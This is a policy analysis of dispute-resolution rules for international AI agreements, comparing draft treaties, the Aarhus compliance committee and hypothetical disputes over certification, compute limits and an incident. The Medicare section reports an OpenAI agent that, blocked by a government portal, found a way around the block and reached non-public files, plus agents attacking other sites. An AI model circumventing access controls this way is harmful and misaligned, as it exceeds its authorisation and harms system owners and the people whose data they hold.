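### The draft against superintelligence

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until this can be done safely. It would ban the largest training runs, require approval and monitoring for medium-sized ones, place inspectors in data centres and limit some research.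 The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Under Article XI, any state party may raise a concern about another's compliance and must notify the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that does not resolve the matter, the complaining government can request an inspection and ask the Council to help decide the matter. The Council can have the agreement's technical body collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.

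If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict AI activities or make the government give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which under Article XII range from cyber operations to military strikes.

Scher and colleagues took much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a government up to 10 days to answer a request for clarification. They halved the time because AI develops quickly, and they hope governments will wait for a ruling before resorting to force. The deadlines cover only the first exchange, and Article XI sets none for the Council's decision. It also doesn't mention a court, whereas the chemical weapons treaty encourages governments to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice.

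#### Who sits on the Council

At first, the Executive Council would have only two members, the United States and China. Suppose Japan suspects that an American developer is secretly training a forbidden model. Japan could demand an explanation from Washington within five days, but an inspection needs consensus on the Council, so the United States could block it. It would be just as hard for the Council to find a violation, because one member cannot outvote the other unless the accused government stands aside. If the developer were Japanese and the United States complained, Japan would have no vote.

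The group had earlier proposed a broader council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, proposes a council of five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected governments. Most decisions, including those on inspections, require a simple majority, and no member has a veto. A majority made up of other members could therefore send inspectors to an American data centre over Washington's objections.

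Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because no AI agreement can work without both countries and because fewer members can respond faster. This may be realistic, and each country would also use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. But this council makes Article XI much more effective against smaller countries than against those two, where most of the leading developers are based.

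#### Where a developer appears

The draft gives a company one way to address the international body in its own name. Under Article VIII, "researchers or organizations" can ask the technical body's research division whether a project counts as restricted research, and can request changes to the definitions. This would help a company that wanted to know in advance whether a new training method was legal. However, the division has no deadline for answering, and the company cannot appeal an unfavourable answer to anyone independent.

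Companies get approval for training runs through governments. In the earlier version, a government reports each medium-sized run before it begins and hands over the training code. If the international agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. If the delay is excessive, the government can appeal to the agency's director or the Executive Council, but the company whose chips are idle cannot. Pioneer was in a similar position while its maize application was held up in Brussels, except that it could sue the Commission in the EU's court.

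Employees have better access than their employers do. Under Article X, an engineer who has evidence of a secret data centre can report it to the technical body, anonymously if she prefers. Governments must protect her from retaliation and offer her asylum, and any contract that forbids her to speak is void. If her government punishes her, it violates the agreement, though another government would still have to raise the violation under Article XI.

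Inspections involve the company only as the owner of the site. Its government must let inspectors in within 24 hours and has a say in who they are. Inspectors must protect sensitive information, but the procedure doesn't give the company a hearing before they arrive or when the Council discusses their findings. The company's engineers could best explain an odd pattern of chip use at the Council's sessions, but they could attend only if invited.

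The company may also bear most of the cost of a ruling. When the Council orders a government to give up AI hardware, much of that hardware is likely to belong to private firms. An owner could seek compensation in its national courts. A foreign owner might also be able to bring a claim against the host government under an investment treaty, as Huawei has done against Sweden.

Article XII goes furthest, allowing protective actions against "a State or other actor", which would include a company, if there is credible evidence that the actor is building superintelligence or is about to. A state party may decide for itself whether there is such evidence. Force must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the acting government must publish its reasons as soon as security permits. The Executive Council then reviews the action, and another government can complain that it was a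 misuse of the article. A company could therefore lose a data centre to sabotage or an air strike without having been a party to a dispute, and only a government could complain on its behalf afterwards.

Scher and colleagues defend such harsh measures by arguing that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, governments would have little time for a long trial. But governments might destroy the wrong building, which is a reason to question the developer first if there is any time, and the draft does not require them to do so.

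### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's regulators enforced international AI standards. Governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

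The proposal would make it harder for a developer to ignore the rules, because a developer that did so would lose foreign customers and possibly its supply of chips. The developer would answer to its own regulator, which would answer to the international organization. A dispute would most likely arise when a government lost its certificate or failed to get one, and that government would be the natural claimant.

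But losing a certificate would also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator downgraded Mexico because its safety authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until September 2023, even though the finding was not about them. A careful AI developer in a badly regulated country would be in the same position, and would have good reason to want its own hearing or a way to get certified separately.

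In 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. A framework convention sets out general aims and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did. CIGI's plan includes a body to rule on disputes, but governments would still have to write the rules on whether a company could appear before it.

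### The one proposal that mentions companies

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, comes closest to offering companies a place in dispute resolution. It calls for international mediation and arbitration, with "binding channels for dispute resolution among governments, enterprises, research institutions, and the public". Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Lenovo and other companies took part, which may partly explain why the list includes enterprises.

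The proposal is only a few sentences long and does not specify whether a company could file against a foreign government or only against another company, whether the respondent would have to consent, or who would choose the arbitrators. Elsewhere, the document gives governments the main responsibility for regulating AI and suggests that international conventions could set out their obligations. A procedure for companies might be part of such a convention or separate from it.

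Its two models differ on whether companies can take part. One is the WTO's dispute system, which only governments can use. The other is the York–Antwerp Rules, which companies adopt in their contracts. They divide the cost among shipowners and cargo owners when a crew sacrifices part of the cargo to save the ship. Under an AI procedure like the WTO's, companies would have to rely on their governments to bring claims. One like the York–Antwerp Rules could let a developer bring a claim against a cloud provider that had accepted the rules, but probably not against a government that had banned its model.

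### Does any of these texts give companies standing?

No agreement in force or open for signature gives a company the right to bring an international dispute over AI in its own name. Neither do the two draft treaties. The World Internet Conference recommends that companies have access to binding procedures, but it has not drafted a rule giving them standing.

Companies made the promises in the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, but neither provides a formal way to bring a complaint against them. Under the treaties and drafts, the respondent is a government.

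| Instrument | Claimant | Respondent | Forum | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Members | Members | Negotiation, the Conference of the Parties or another agreed method | Not in force; no ruling unless both sides agree to one |
| AI article in DEPA | Member governments | Member governments | Mediation, then arbitration | Binding procedure, but only a duty to "endeavour" |
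| Seoul commitments | Nobody | None formally; 16 companies made the original promises | None | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Nobody | None formally; six companies made the promises | None; Trump promised an overseer | Voluntary |
| Compute-cap draft (Miotti) | State parties | State parties | Negotiation or another agreed method | Draft; no compulsory ruling |
| Superintelligence draft (Scher and colleagues) | State parties | State parties, though force can also be used against companies | Executive Council | Draft; restrictions, loss of hardware, calls for sanctions |
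| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | Probably governments | Probably the certifying organization | Not settled | Proposal; trade bans on uncertified countries |
| CIGI framework convention | Not settled | Not settled | Adjudication body | Proposal |
| World Internet Conference | Governments, companies, researchers and the public | Not settled | Mediation and arbitration | Proposal; results would bind |

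## Which rules are possible, and how would three AI disputes run under each?

Negotiators who wanted to give companies a place in AI disputes could choose among five main rules and combine some of them. Most of these rules have already been tried in other treaties, which negotiators could borrow from.

A states-only rule makes governments the only claimants and respondents, as at the WTO.

A petition rule also limits formal disputes to governments, but it lets companies and other private persons complain about a government to a treaty body, which investigates and makes recommendations.

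A technical-review rule lets a company ask independent experts a question of fact, such as how much computation a training run used. The experts do not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty.

Under a licence rule, a developer agrees to respond to complaints when it accepts a licence to train or sell its models, much as mining companies do in their seabed contracts and clothing brands did in the Bangladesh Accord. The licence can also give the developer a right to sue, but it doesn't have to.

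Full standing lets companies file complaints in their own names and requires them to answer complaints from others, whether or not they hold a licence. The preshipment review gives exporters and inspection firms similar standing, but only in disputes about a single inspection.

### How the public complains under the Aarhus Convention

The best-known petition procedure belongs to the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 environmental treaty with 48 members, including the UK and the EU. The convention gives people rights to environmental information, a say in environmental decisions and a hearing in court. In 2002 its members created a Compliance Committee, which now has nine independent experts. Companies can use the petition procedure too, because the convention's definition of "the public" includes legal persons.

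UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, hosts the convention. Its *Review of Compliance* (2004) contains the committee's founding rules, which set few barriers for complainants. A complaint must be written and include supporting information. The committee can reject it for being anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or incompatible with the convention. It should also consider whether the complainant could have gone to a national court, unless a court case would take unreasonably long or obviously achieve nothing. A government that joins the convention can refuse complaints from the public for up to four years.

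The accused government has five months to reply. The committee can then hold a hearing and consult experts, but it needs the government's consent to gather information in that country. Both sides can take part in the discussion and comment on the draft findings. Proceedings are open by default, although the committee must protect commercial secrets it received in confidence. If a complainant fears reprisals, the committee must also hide their identity, even from governments.

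The committee's findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, which gathers every four years. The meeting can make recommendations, declare that a government is in breach, issue a caution or suspend the government's special rights under the convention. Compensation does not appear in the rules.

By October 2024 the committee had received 210 complaints from the public and only three from member governments, according to its vice-chair, Clément, in *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*. Under a states-only rule, most of the public's complaints would probably never have reached an international body. One led to a finding in 2025 that Portugal had failed to respect people's rights to information and participation over a planned lithium mine, as Portugal Resident (2025) reported. But 35% of the public's complaints have been rejected as inadmissible or closed without findings, according to Landmark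 Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*, a blog by British barristers.

Governments often do little after losing. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020) examined the committee's rulings from 2004 to 2012 on access to courts and found some compliance in fewer than 41% of cases and no recorded progress in the rest. It concludes that compliance depended mainly on what the committee had asked for and on circumstances in the country, and less on whether the rulings were binding.

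Lawyers disagree about whether the committee's findings are binding once the Meeting of the Parties has endorsed them. Schneider and Andrusevych's *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (2026) calls their binding character "undisputed". Ebbesson, who led the committee for a decade, makes the more cautious claim in *Ten years a chair* (2025) that endorsed findings have significant legal effect on how to interpret the convention.

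Governments can also resist a finding by refusing to endorse it. In October 2025 the committee upheld a 2017 complaint about the bill that carried EU law into British law after Brexit, and criticized the UK for not routinely consulting the public on draft environmental laws. At the Meeting of the Parties that November, the UK refused to endorse this finding or another about the high cost of environmental lawsuits. Day's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that the UK first proposed postponing the findings about every country for four years. The members postponed only the UK's, according to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025). When the committee asked in April 2026 for a plan to comply, the UK declined because the meeting had not endorsed the decision. The meeting has so far worked by consensus, so an accused government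 can delay its own case.

The committee is also short of money. At the end of 2025, the convention had only about $20,000 available for 2026. The committee's experts are volunteers. In *Aarhus Convention*, Martins (2026), a campaigner, accuses governments of withholding contributions because they dislike the committee's findings. Ebbesson worries most that the caseload has kept the committee from reviewing complaints promptly. In the Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties (WGP 30)* (2026), the EU and its members say they are open to revising the committee's founding rules, which could help or weaken it.

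A similar committee for AI would let developers complain without their government's help. But the British complaint took about eight years, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then.

### A certified model that another country refuses

Suppose several countries agree on a safety standard for AI models and promise to accept any model that one of them certifies. Canada certifies a model made by a Canadian developer. Chile's regulator finds that the model will help make a chemical weapon if asked in Spanish, although it refuses in English, so Chile keeps the model off its market. The developer replies that the testers had switched off a filter that comes with the product.

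Each side holds part of the evidence. The developer has the model, the filter and the original test records, and it wants to keep the filter's design secret from competitors and from people who might try to defeat it. Chile has its testers' questions and the model's answers, which it cannot safely publish because they might help someone make the weapon.

Under a states-only rule, Canada would have to bring the case against Chile, and it might decline if it wanted something else from Chile. The developer's evidence would reach the panel through Canadian officials. Chile could keep its ban during the case, as governments generally do at the WTO. If Canada won, Chile would have to lift the ban or bring it into line with the treaty, but the developer would get nothing for its lost sales.

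With a right of petition, the developer could complain about Chile directly. A Chilean consumer group could complain about Canada if it thought the Canadian tests had been careless. The committee could recommend that Chile reconsider or that Canada test models in more languages, but either government could ignore the recommendation.

A technical review would deal with the disagreement about the filter. Experts could install the product as customers receive it, ask the Chilean testers' questions in a secure laboratory and count how often the model gave dangerous answers. They could do this in weeks and publish the count without the questions. But if the model failed once in 10,000 attempts, the experts could not say whether Chile had to accept that failure rate, because the answer would depend on the treaty.

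A licence rule would mainly help Chile. If the developer had known about the problem in Spanish and left it out of its application, Chile or the treaty body could bring a case against it, and the developer could lose its certificate in every member country. A developer that had done nothing wrong would still need Canada to challenge the ban, unless its licence included a right to sue.

Full standing would let the developer bring its own case against Chile, choose its arguments and perhaps claim compensation. Chile could also bring a case against the developer. The drafters would have to decide whether the tribunal could suspend the ban before its final ruling. If it could, Chile might have to allow a model that its regulator believes can help make a chemical weapon.

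### A training run close to the limit

Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, which are the individual calculations that chips perform. Scher and colleagues propose a limit ten times lower, at 10²⁴, with approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. A Japanese developer uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so the most the chips could have done is:

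10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 = 2.59 × 10²⁵ operations

Chips never reach this maximum over a whole run, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Engineers call the share of the maximum that chips achieve "utilisation".

- At 40% utilisation, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is 4% over the limit.
- At 35%, the total is about 9.1 × 10²⁴, which is 9% under it.

The run breaks the treaty if utilisation was above about 38.6%. South Korea suspects it was, and the developer says it was 35%. Japan freezes the finished model, so nobody may use it or train it further until the matter is settled.

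Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from sales records and the length of the run from electricity use, but the developer has the logs that show how heavily the chips were used. Outsiders can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of text it processed. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A model with 300 billion parameters would reach the limit after about 5.6 trillion tokens, but the developer also holds the token count.

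Even the logs may not settle the matter if the treaty defines operations badly. Developers often make chips repeat some calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. A developer that leaves out the repeats could honestly report 35%, while an inspector who includes them gets 40% from the same logs.

Under a states-only rule, South Korea would file against Japan, and Japan would have to use its own law to get the logs from the developer. If South Korea had to prove that utilisation was above 38.6%, missing logs would help Japan. The treaty could instead require Japan to show that the run stayed under the limit once there was good evidence that it might have exceeded it. Japan could still win if the treaty required only reasonable supervision and Japan had provided it. Japan could also lift the freeze at any time unless the treaty forbade that.

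Under a petition rule, a rival developer or a worried engineer could complain that Japan was enforcing the limit poorly. A committee that followed the Aarhus rules would hide the engineer's identity if she feared reprisals. But it would need Japan's consent to collect evidence there, and it would address its recommendations to Japan, not to the developer.

A technical review suits this dispute because the main question has a numerical answer. If the developer was telling the truth, it would also have a reason to ask for a review, since the freeze is costing it money. Experts could read the logs at the developer's offices and publish only the total and a margin of error, which would keep the model's design and training data secret.

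Under a licence rule, the treaty body could bring a case directly against the developer. The licence could require developers to keep utilisation logs and treat losing them as a breach, so a developer could not escape liability by deleting them. The tribunal could fine the developer, revoke its licence or order it to delete the model.

Full standing would also let rival developers bring cases. A company that had stopped its own training run just below the limit would have a fair complaint, but it would also want to see how the Japanese developer trains its models. The tribunal could let only the rival's outside lawyers and experts read the logs, as courts sometimes do in trade secret cases. The Japanese developer could also bring a case against Japan to have the freeze lifted.

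### The OpenAI agent and Medicare

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered, without permission, a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending while evaluating an unreleased model. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the agent from some information and the agent found a way around the block. It reached public and non-public files. OpenAI says these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

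The breach happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests. On 10 September, about 12 weeks after the breach, it emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

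The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public five days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticized OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

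On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had warned more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

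OpenAI says it now notifies those affected by an incident even before it fully understands what happened. It told the government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would support the law. Australia also plans broader AI safety legislation for 2027.

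#### What forum was there?

Australia could not bring a case against OpenAI before any international body. The parliamentary inquiry could question the company but could not rule on liability. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. A violation may be hard to prove, because computer-crime laws usually require intent, and OpenAI says it did not intend what the agent did. An Australian group could have complained to the country's OECD contact point, but it could not have made OpenAI hand over its logs. In a claim against the United States, Australia would have had to show that the American government had failed in a duty of its own.

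A treaty could have required developers to notify an affected government within, say, 72 hours of discovering a breach. OpenAI would then have had to tell Australia by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks before it did. The treaty could also have required each government to name an office to handle such warnings day and night. The email about Medicare went unnoticed for about 36 hours, and another week passed before it reached the prime minister's office.

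Services Australia could check its own server records, but OpenAI holds the records of what the agent did. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Each hour of that search costs about as much as the Aarhus Convention had available for all of 2026. A treaty body with a budget that small could not repeat the search, but it might be able to check one incident.

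#### How the five rules would apply

Under a states-only rule, Australia could file against the United States. It would have a good case if the treaty required governments to make their developers report breaches quickly and the United States had no such law. The remedy would probably be a recommendation that the United States adopt one.

A petition rule would let an Australian patient complain about the United States without waiting for her government to act. She could also complain about the Australian government's old and poorly protected portal, if the treaty covered that, but she could not complain about OpenAI.

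A technical review could check OpenAI's statement about patient records if the experts could see both the company's logs and the agency's. The result would matter to the millions of people whose records Medicare holds, even if it only confirmed the statement.

Under a licence, Australia could bring a case against OpenAI for its late notice and claim the cost of the investigation. The treaty body could also order OpenAI to stop testing unreleased agents on the open internet until its controls passed an inspection. In reality, Australia shut its own portal and OpenAI decided for itself what to change in its tests.

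Under full standing, Australia would have the same claim even if OpenAI had no licence. Private victims such as Hugging Face, an American technology firm that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, could also file claims. OpenAI could file a case against Australia if it reacted by banning all the company's products.

Under any of these rules, the security weakness would have to stay secret until Services Australia repaired it. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing unless both sides agreed. That was reasonable while the portal was open to attack, but OpenAI could have warned the agency in August without telling the public.

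### The five rules compared

| | Refused model | Training run | Medicare breach | Safety measure during the case | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under every rule | Developer and Chile hold the evidence | Developer holds the evidence | OpenAI and Services Australia hold the evidence | Chile's ban, Japan's freeze or a limit on OpenAI's tests | Covers weapons information, model design and security flaws |
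| States only | Canada files against Chile; Chile may have to change its ban | South Korea files against Japan; Japan may have to enforce the limit | Australia files against the US; the US may have to require reporting | Stays unless the government lifts it | Governments decide what to submit |
| Petition | Developer complains about Chile; recommendation | Rival or engineer complains about Japan; recommendation | Patient complains about the US or Australia; recommendation | Stays | Open by default, with exceptions |
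| Technical review | Developer asks; experts test the product | Developer asks; experts calculate the total | Australia asks; experts check for access to patient records | Stays if the treaty says so | Experts see everything and publish only the answer |
| Licence | Chile or treaty body files against developer; loss of certificate | Treaty body files against developer; fine, deletion or loss of licence | Australia or treaty body files against OpenAI; costs, fine or limits on tests | Licence can require the developer to obey it meanwhile | Licence sets the terms |
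| Full standing | Developer files against Chile; ban lifted or compensation | Rival files against developer, or developer against Japan; penalty or end of freeze | Australia or private victims file against OpenAI; compensation | Tribunal might suspend it unless the treaty forbids that | Tribunal limits who can read the evidence |

### A model clause for technical review

A technical review could be added to any of the other rules, including the states-only rule. In the draft below, a "safety order" is an order from a government or treaty body that restricts the training, release or use of an AI system in order to reduce danger.

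1. A developer that a safety order directly affects, or any state party, may request a technical review of a question of fact on which the order depends. A state party may also request a review of an AI incident that has affected it.
2. Within five working days, the Secretariat shall appoint three experts who have no financial interest in the developer or its competitors. No government or developer may block the appointments.
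3. The experts may inspect any relevant records. Each state party shall ensure that developers in its jurisdiction provide them. If a government or developer withholds records without good reason, the experts may assume that the records do not support its case.
4. The experts shall keep confidential information secret. They shall publish their answer, its margin of error and as much of their reasoning as they safely can.
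5. The experts shall send their draft to those concerned for comment and report within 20 working days of their appointment. They may extend this deadline once, by up to 20 working days.
6. A request for review does not suspend the safety order. The order stays in force until the authority that issued it, or a court with power over that authority, changes or ends it.
7. Within 10 working days of the report, the authority shall decide whether to keep, change or end the order and shall publish its reasons. Either side may use the report in any later dispute.

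Paragraph 1 gives the developer access without letting it bring a general complaint about a government's policy. It also covers the Medicare breach, where there was no safety order to review. A developer could wear down a small regulator with repeated requests for review, so the treaty should probably require new evidence for a second review of the same question.

Paragraph 2 removes the veto a respondent has over an IPPC expert committee. Finding neutral experts may still be hard, as it was in the dispute over citrus black spot. Many people who can read the logs of a large training run work for a developer or own shares in one, so the Secretariat would have to recruit from universities and government institutes and pay enough for people to accept.

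Paragraph 3 puts the duty to produce records on governments because the developer may not have signed anything. The assumption about withheld records matters most in the dispute over the Japanese training run, where the developer could otherwise win by saying nothing. "Good reason" has to cover real military secrets, but a government could abuse the exception.

Paragraph 4 requires a margin of error because the true figure may be close to a limit. If the experts put utilisation between 36% and 40%, the total would be between 9.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵, and they could not tell whether the run had exceeded the limit. The treaty should specify who wins in that case. It could also prevent some of these disputes by requiring developers to have any run above 8 × 10²⁴ measured independently from the start.

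Paragraph 5's right to comment on a draft comes from the Aarhus committee. An engineer could use it to point out that the experts had counted repeated calculations twice. The experts would have twenty working days, more than the eight allowed for a preshipment review, but training logs are harder to check than an invoice. They could not search all 50 petabytes of OpenAI's data in that time, so a review of an incident would have to be limited to a narrow question.

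Paragraph 6 keeps a dangerous model off the market while the experts work. A mistaken order would cost the developer up to 11 weeks of sales, including the time for appointments and the government's decision. Lifting a justified order too early could do irreversible harm, for example if someone copied the model in the meantime. The mention of a court preserves any rights the developer already has under national law.

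Paragraph 7 requires a government to answer the experts' report. The government can still keep an order that the findings do not support. The developer would then have to go to a national court or ask its own government to bring a case, but it could at least show them the published report.

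## What are the arguments for and against giving companies standing?

Most of the debate about AI companies' power concerns who writes the rules, and few writers ask who should be able to file a complaint. The arguments about standing come mainly from trade and investment law, where scholars have disagreed about it for decades.

### Claims that governments drop

Ibrahim Shihata, who ran the investment-arbitration centre ICSID from 1983 to 2000, argued that letting investors file their own claims takes disputes out of politics. A company with a good case no longer has to wait until its government finds it convenient to act, as South Africa's citrus growers have had to, and the government avoids a quarrel with a friendly country. AI developers could easily face the same problem. If the United States wrongly shut a South Korean developer out of its market, Seoul might hesitate to bring a case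 against the country that helps defend it.

The best argument against giving companies standing comes from the American law professor Alan Sykes (2005), who says governments are often right to drop claims. A trade agreement is a bargain between governments, and both may be better off if they overlook some of each other's breaches. A company that has lost sales because of a breach has no reason to overlook it. Sykes thinks the case for standing is stronger in investment treaties, because governments sign them to attract foreign money and investors trust a government's promises more if they can enforce them.

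An AI safety agreement could contain both kinds of promise. A cap on training runs is a bargain between governments, so Sykes's reasoning favours leaving its enforcement to them. A promise to admit certified models is partly meant to persuade developers to pay for testing, and they may not bother if a government can break it freely. Sykes's answer therefore works better against claims about the cap than against claims about certification. (Overlooking a forbidden training run could be very dangerous, but the developer under investigation is the last company that would complain about that.)

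Giving companies standing may not keep diplomats out of their disputes either. Geoffrey Gertz, Srividya Jandhyala and Lauge Poulsen (2018) studied American diplomacy on behalf of investors and found little evidence that officials intervened less when the investors could go to arbitration.

### Evidence and compliance

The leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A tribunal that hears only from governments may therefore get its facts second-hand.

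That is a good reason to question developers, but a tribunal could do so without making them claimants. The biotech panel's problem was that it couldn't summon company witnesses, and an AI treaty could give its tribunal that power. Claimants also choose which evidence to file, so standing without that power might bring out only the evidence that helps the developer. The developer's figures may be hard to compare with anyone else's, too. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they share no benchmark. Unlike a claimant, a witness has no chance to correct the tribunal's mistakes, but a right to comment on draft findings would provide one.

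Companies might also comply more readily if they can contest errors. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of Chicago residents by the psychologist Tom Tyler, found that people who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more inclined to see the law as legitimate and to obey it. This may not hold for companies, whose lawyers may treat a hearing as one more tactic. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Orla Mining changed its practices at Camino Rojo without having had standing, presumably because of the threat to its gold exports. NORI had standing and used it to challenge the regulator's questions, although the regulator had explained them badly. A quick hearing with published reasons would probably achieve most of any gain in compliance, and a national court could provide that hearing.

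### Companies with the powers of states

Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue in *The AI Power Paradox* that a few technology companies have powers that only states used to have. They say a handful of companies outside China decide what AI models can do, who may use them and where. In their view, governments "neither understand nor control AI", and any system of rules that leaves out the companies is "doomed to fail". Bremmer is a political analyst. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI developer, Inflection AI, when the essay appeared, so he had a stake in how AI is governed.

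In their essay, Bremmer and Suleyman propose less than full standing for companies. They say companies should attend summits and sign any agreements on AI but should not have the same rights as states, which should keep a final veto over policy. That veto would be hard to reconcile with a tribunal that could overturn a government's ban at a company's request. Bremmer and Suleyman also want the rules to bind companies, which supports making companies respondents at least as much as it supports making them claimants.

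Both men have more recently emphasised public oversight. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) no longer describes a simple contest between companies and states. He sees American technology firms gaining influence over their own government while Beijing keeps Chinese firms under control, and he calls the favoured American firms "shielded by the state but not accountable to it". In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), he says that neither the tech companies nor the US government can govern AI alone. In Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*, Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, defends regulation and praises standards bodies that include industry, the public and Congress.

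If Bremmer is right about the United States, its best-connected developers hardly need standing, because the US government would take up their complaints anyway. Standing would matter more to developers without those connections.

Events in 2026 also suggest that the 2023 essay overstated how independent the companies are. The US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that this forced the company to disable both. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. China's government reined in its technology giants between 2020 and 2023, which Chesterman estimates wiped out trillions of dollars in share value.

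Most other governments have much less leverage. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. The institute could not require the test because the British system is voluntary. Rules made without the companies might work if the United States and China enforced them, but would probably fail if only Britain did.

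Companies can already influence the rules without any role in disputes. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, the heads of several leading developers sat with heads of government, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to agree only if civil society can take part and the standards are enforceable. (Google and Meta are among the think tank's donors.)

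Chesterman sees a strong argument that technology companies too big to regulate are too big. On that view, governments should reduce the companies' power, and a right to sue governments would increase it. This is a fair reply to Bremmer and Suleyman, though breaking up the leading American developers would require the American government's cooperation. Bremmer and Suleyman's argument is still a good reason to consult companies and to bind them, but it gives little support to letting them bring cases.

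### Delay, and who would file

Opponents of investor–state arbitration object that companies can use claims to delay public-health and environmental rules. New Zealand delayed its plain-packaging law for tobacco while Australia's was under legal challenge, which gives the objection some support. Delay would be especially useful to an AI developer, because a few extra months on the market may cover much of a model's commercial life.

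A treaty can answer part of this objection by keeping safety orders in force during a dispute, so that developers can't gain time by filing. Officials may still hesitate to issue an order that could cost their government hundreds of millions of dollars, so the treaty could also rule out compensation for any order that a government made in good faith on the evidence it had. Together, these protections would answer most of the objection, although governments would still face legal fees when companies file claims.

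Companies could also use complaints to hurt their competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or making it harder for smaller firms to enter the market. He was not talking about treaty disputes, but a leading developer with full standing could also hold back a start-up by filing one complaint after another against it. Making the loser pay costs would discourage weak cases, but not from companies that can easily afford to lose.

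Rich developers would probably file most of the cases. Gus Van Harten and Pavel Malysheuski (2016) found that the financial gains from investment arbitration had gone overwhelmingly to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and to very wealthy individuals. The imbalance could be even greater in AI. According to Segal, private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, and the country had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025. He warns that large technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over tax or regulation. A small government might then have to defend a case brought by the company that runs its hospitals' software.

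Supporters of standing usually reply that rich companies also do best when only states can file, as Kodak's expensive petition showed. Standing would at least help a small developer whose ministry ignores it, but a small government would still need lawyers and technical experts. A treaty that admits companies should therefore also pay for both.

### Secrets and duties

General Joshua Rudd, who heads the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", according to Persuasion. A dispute over such a model could produce a case file that criminals and spies would want to read.

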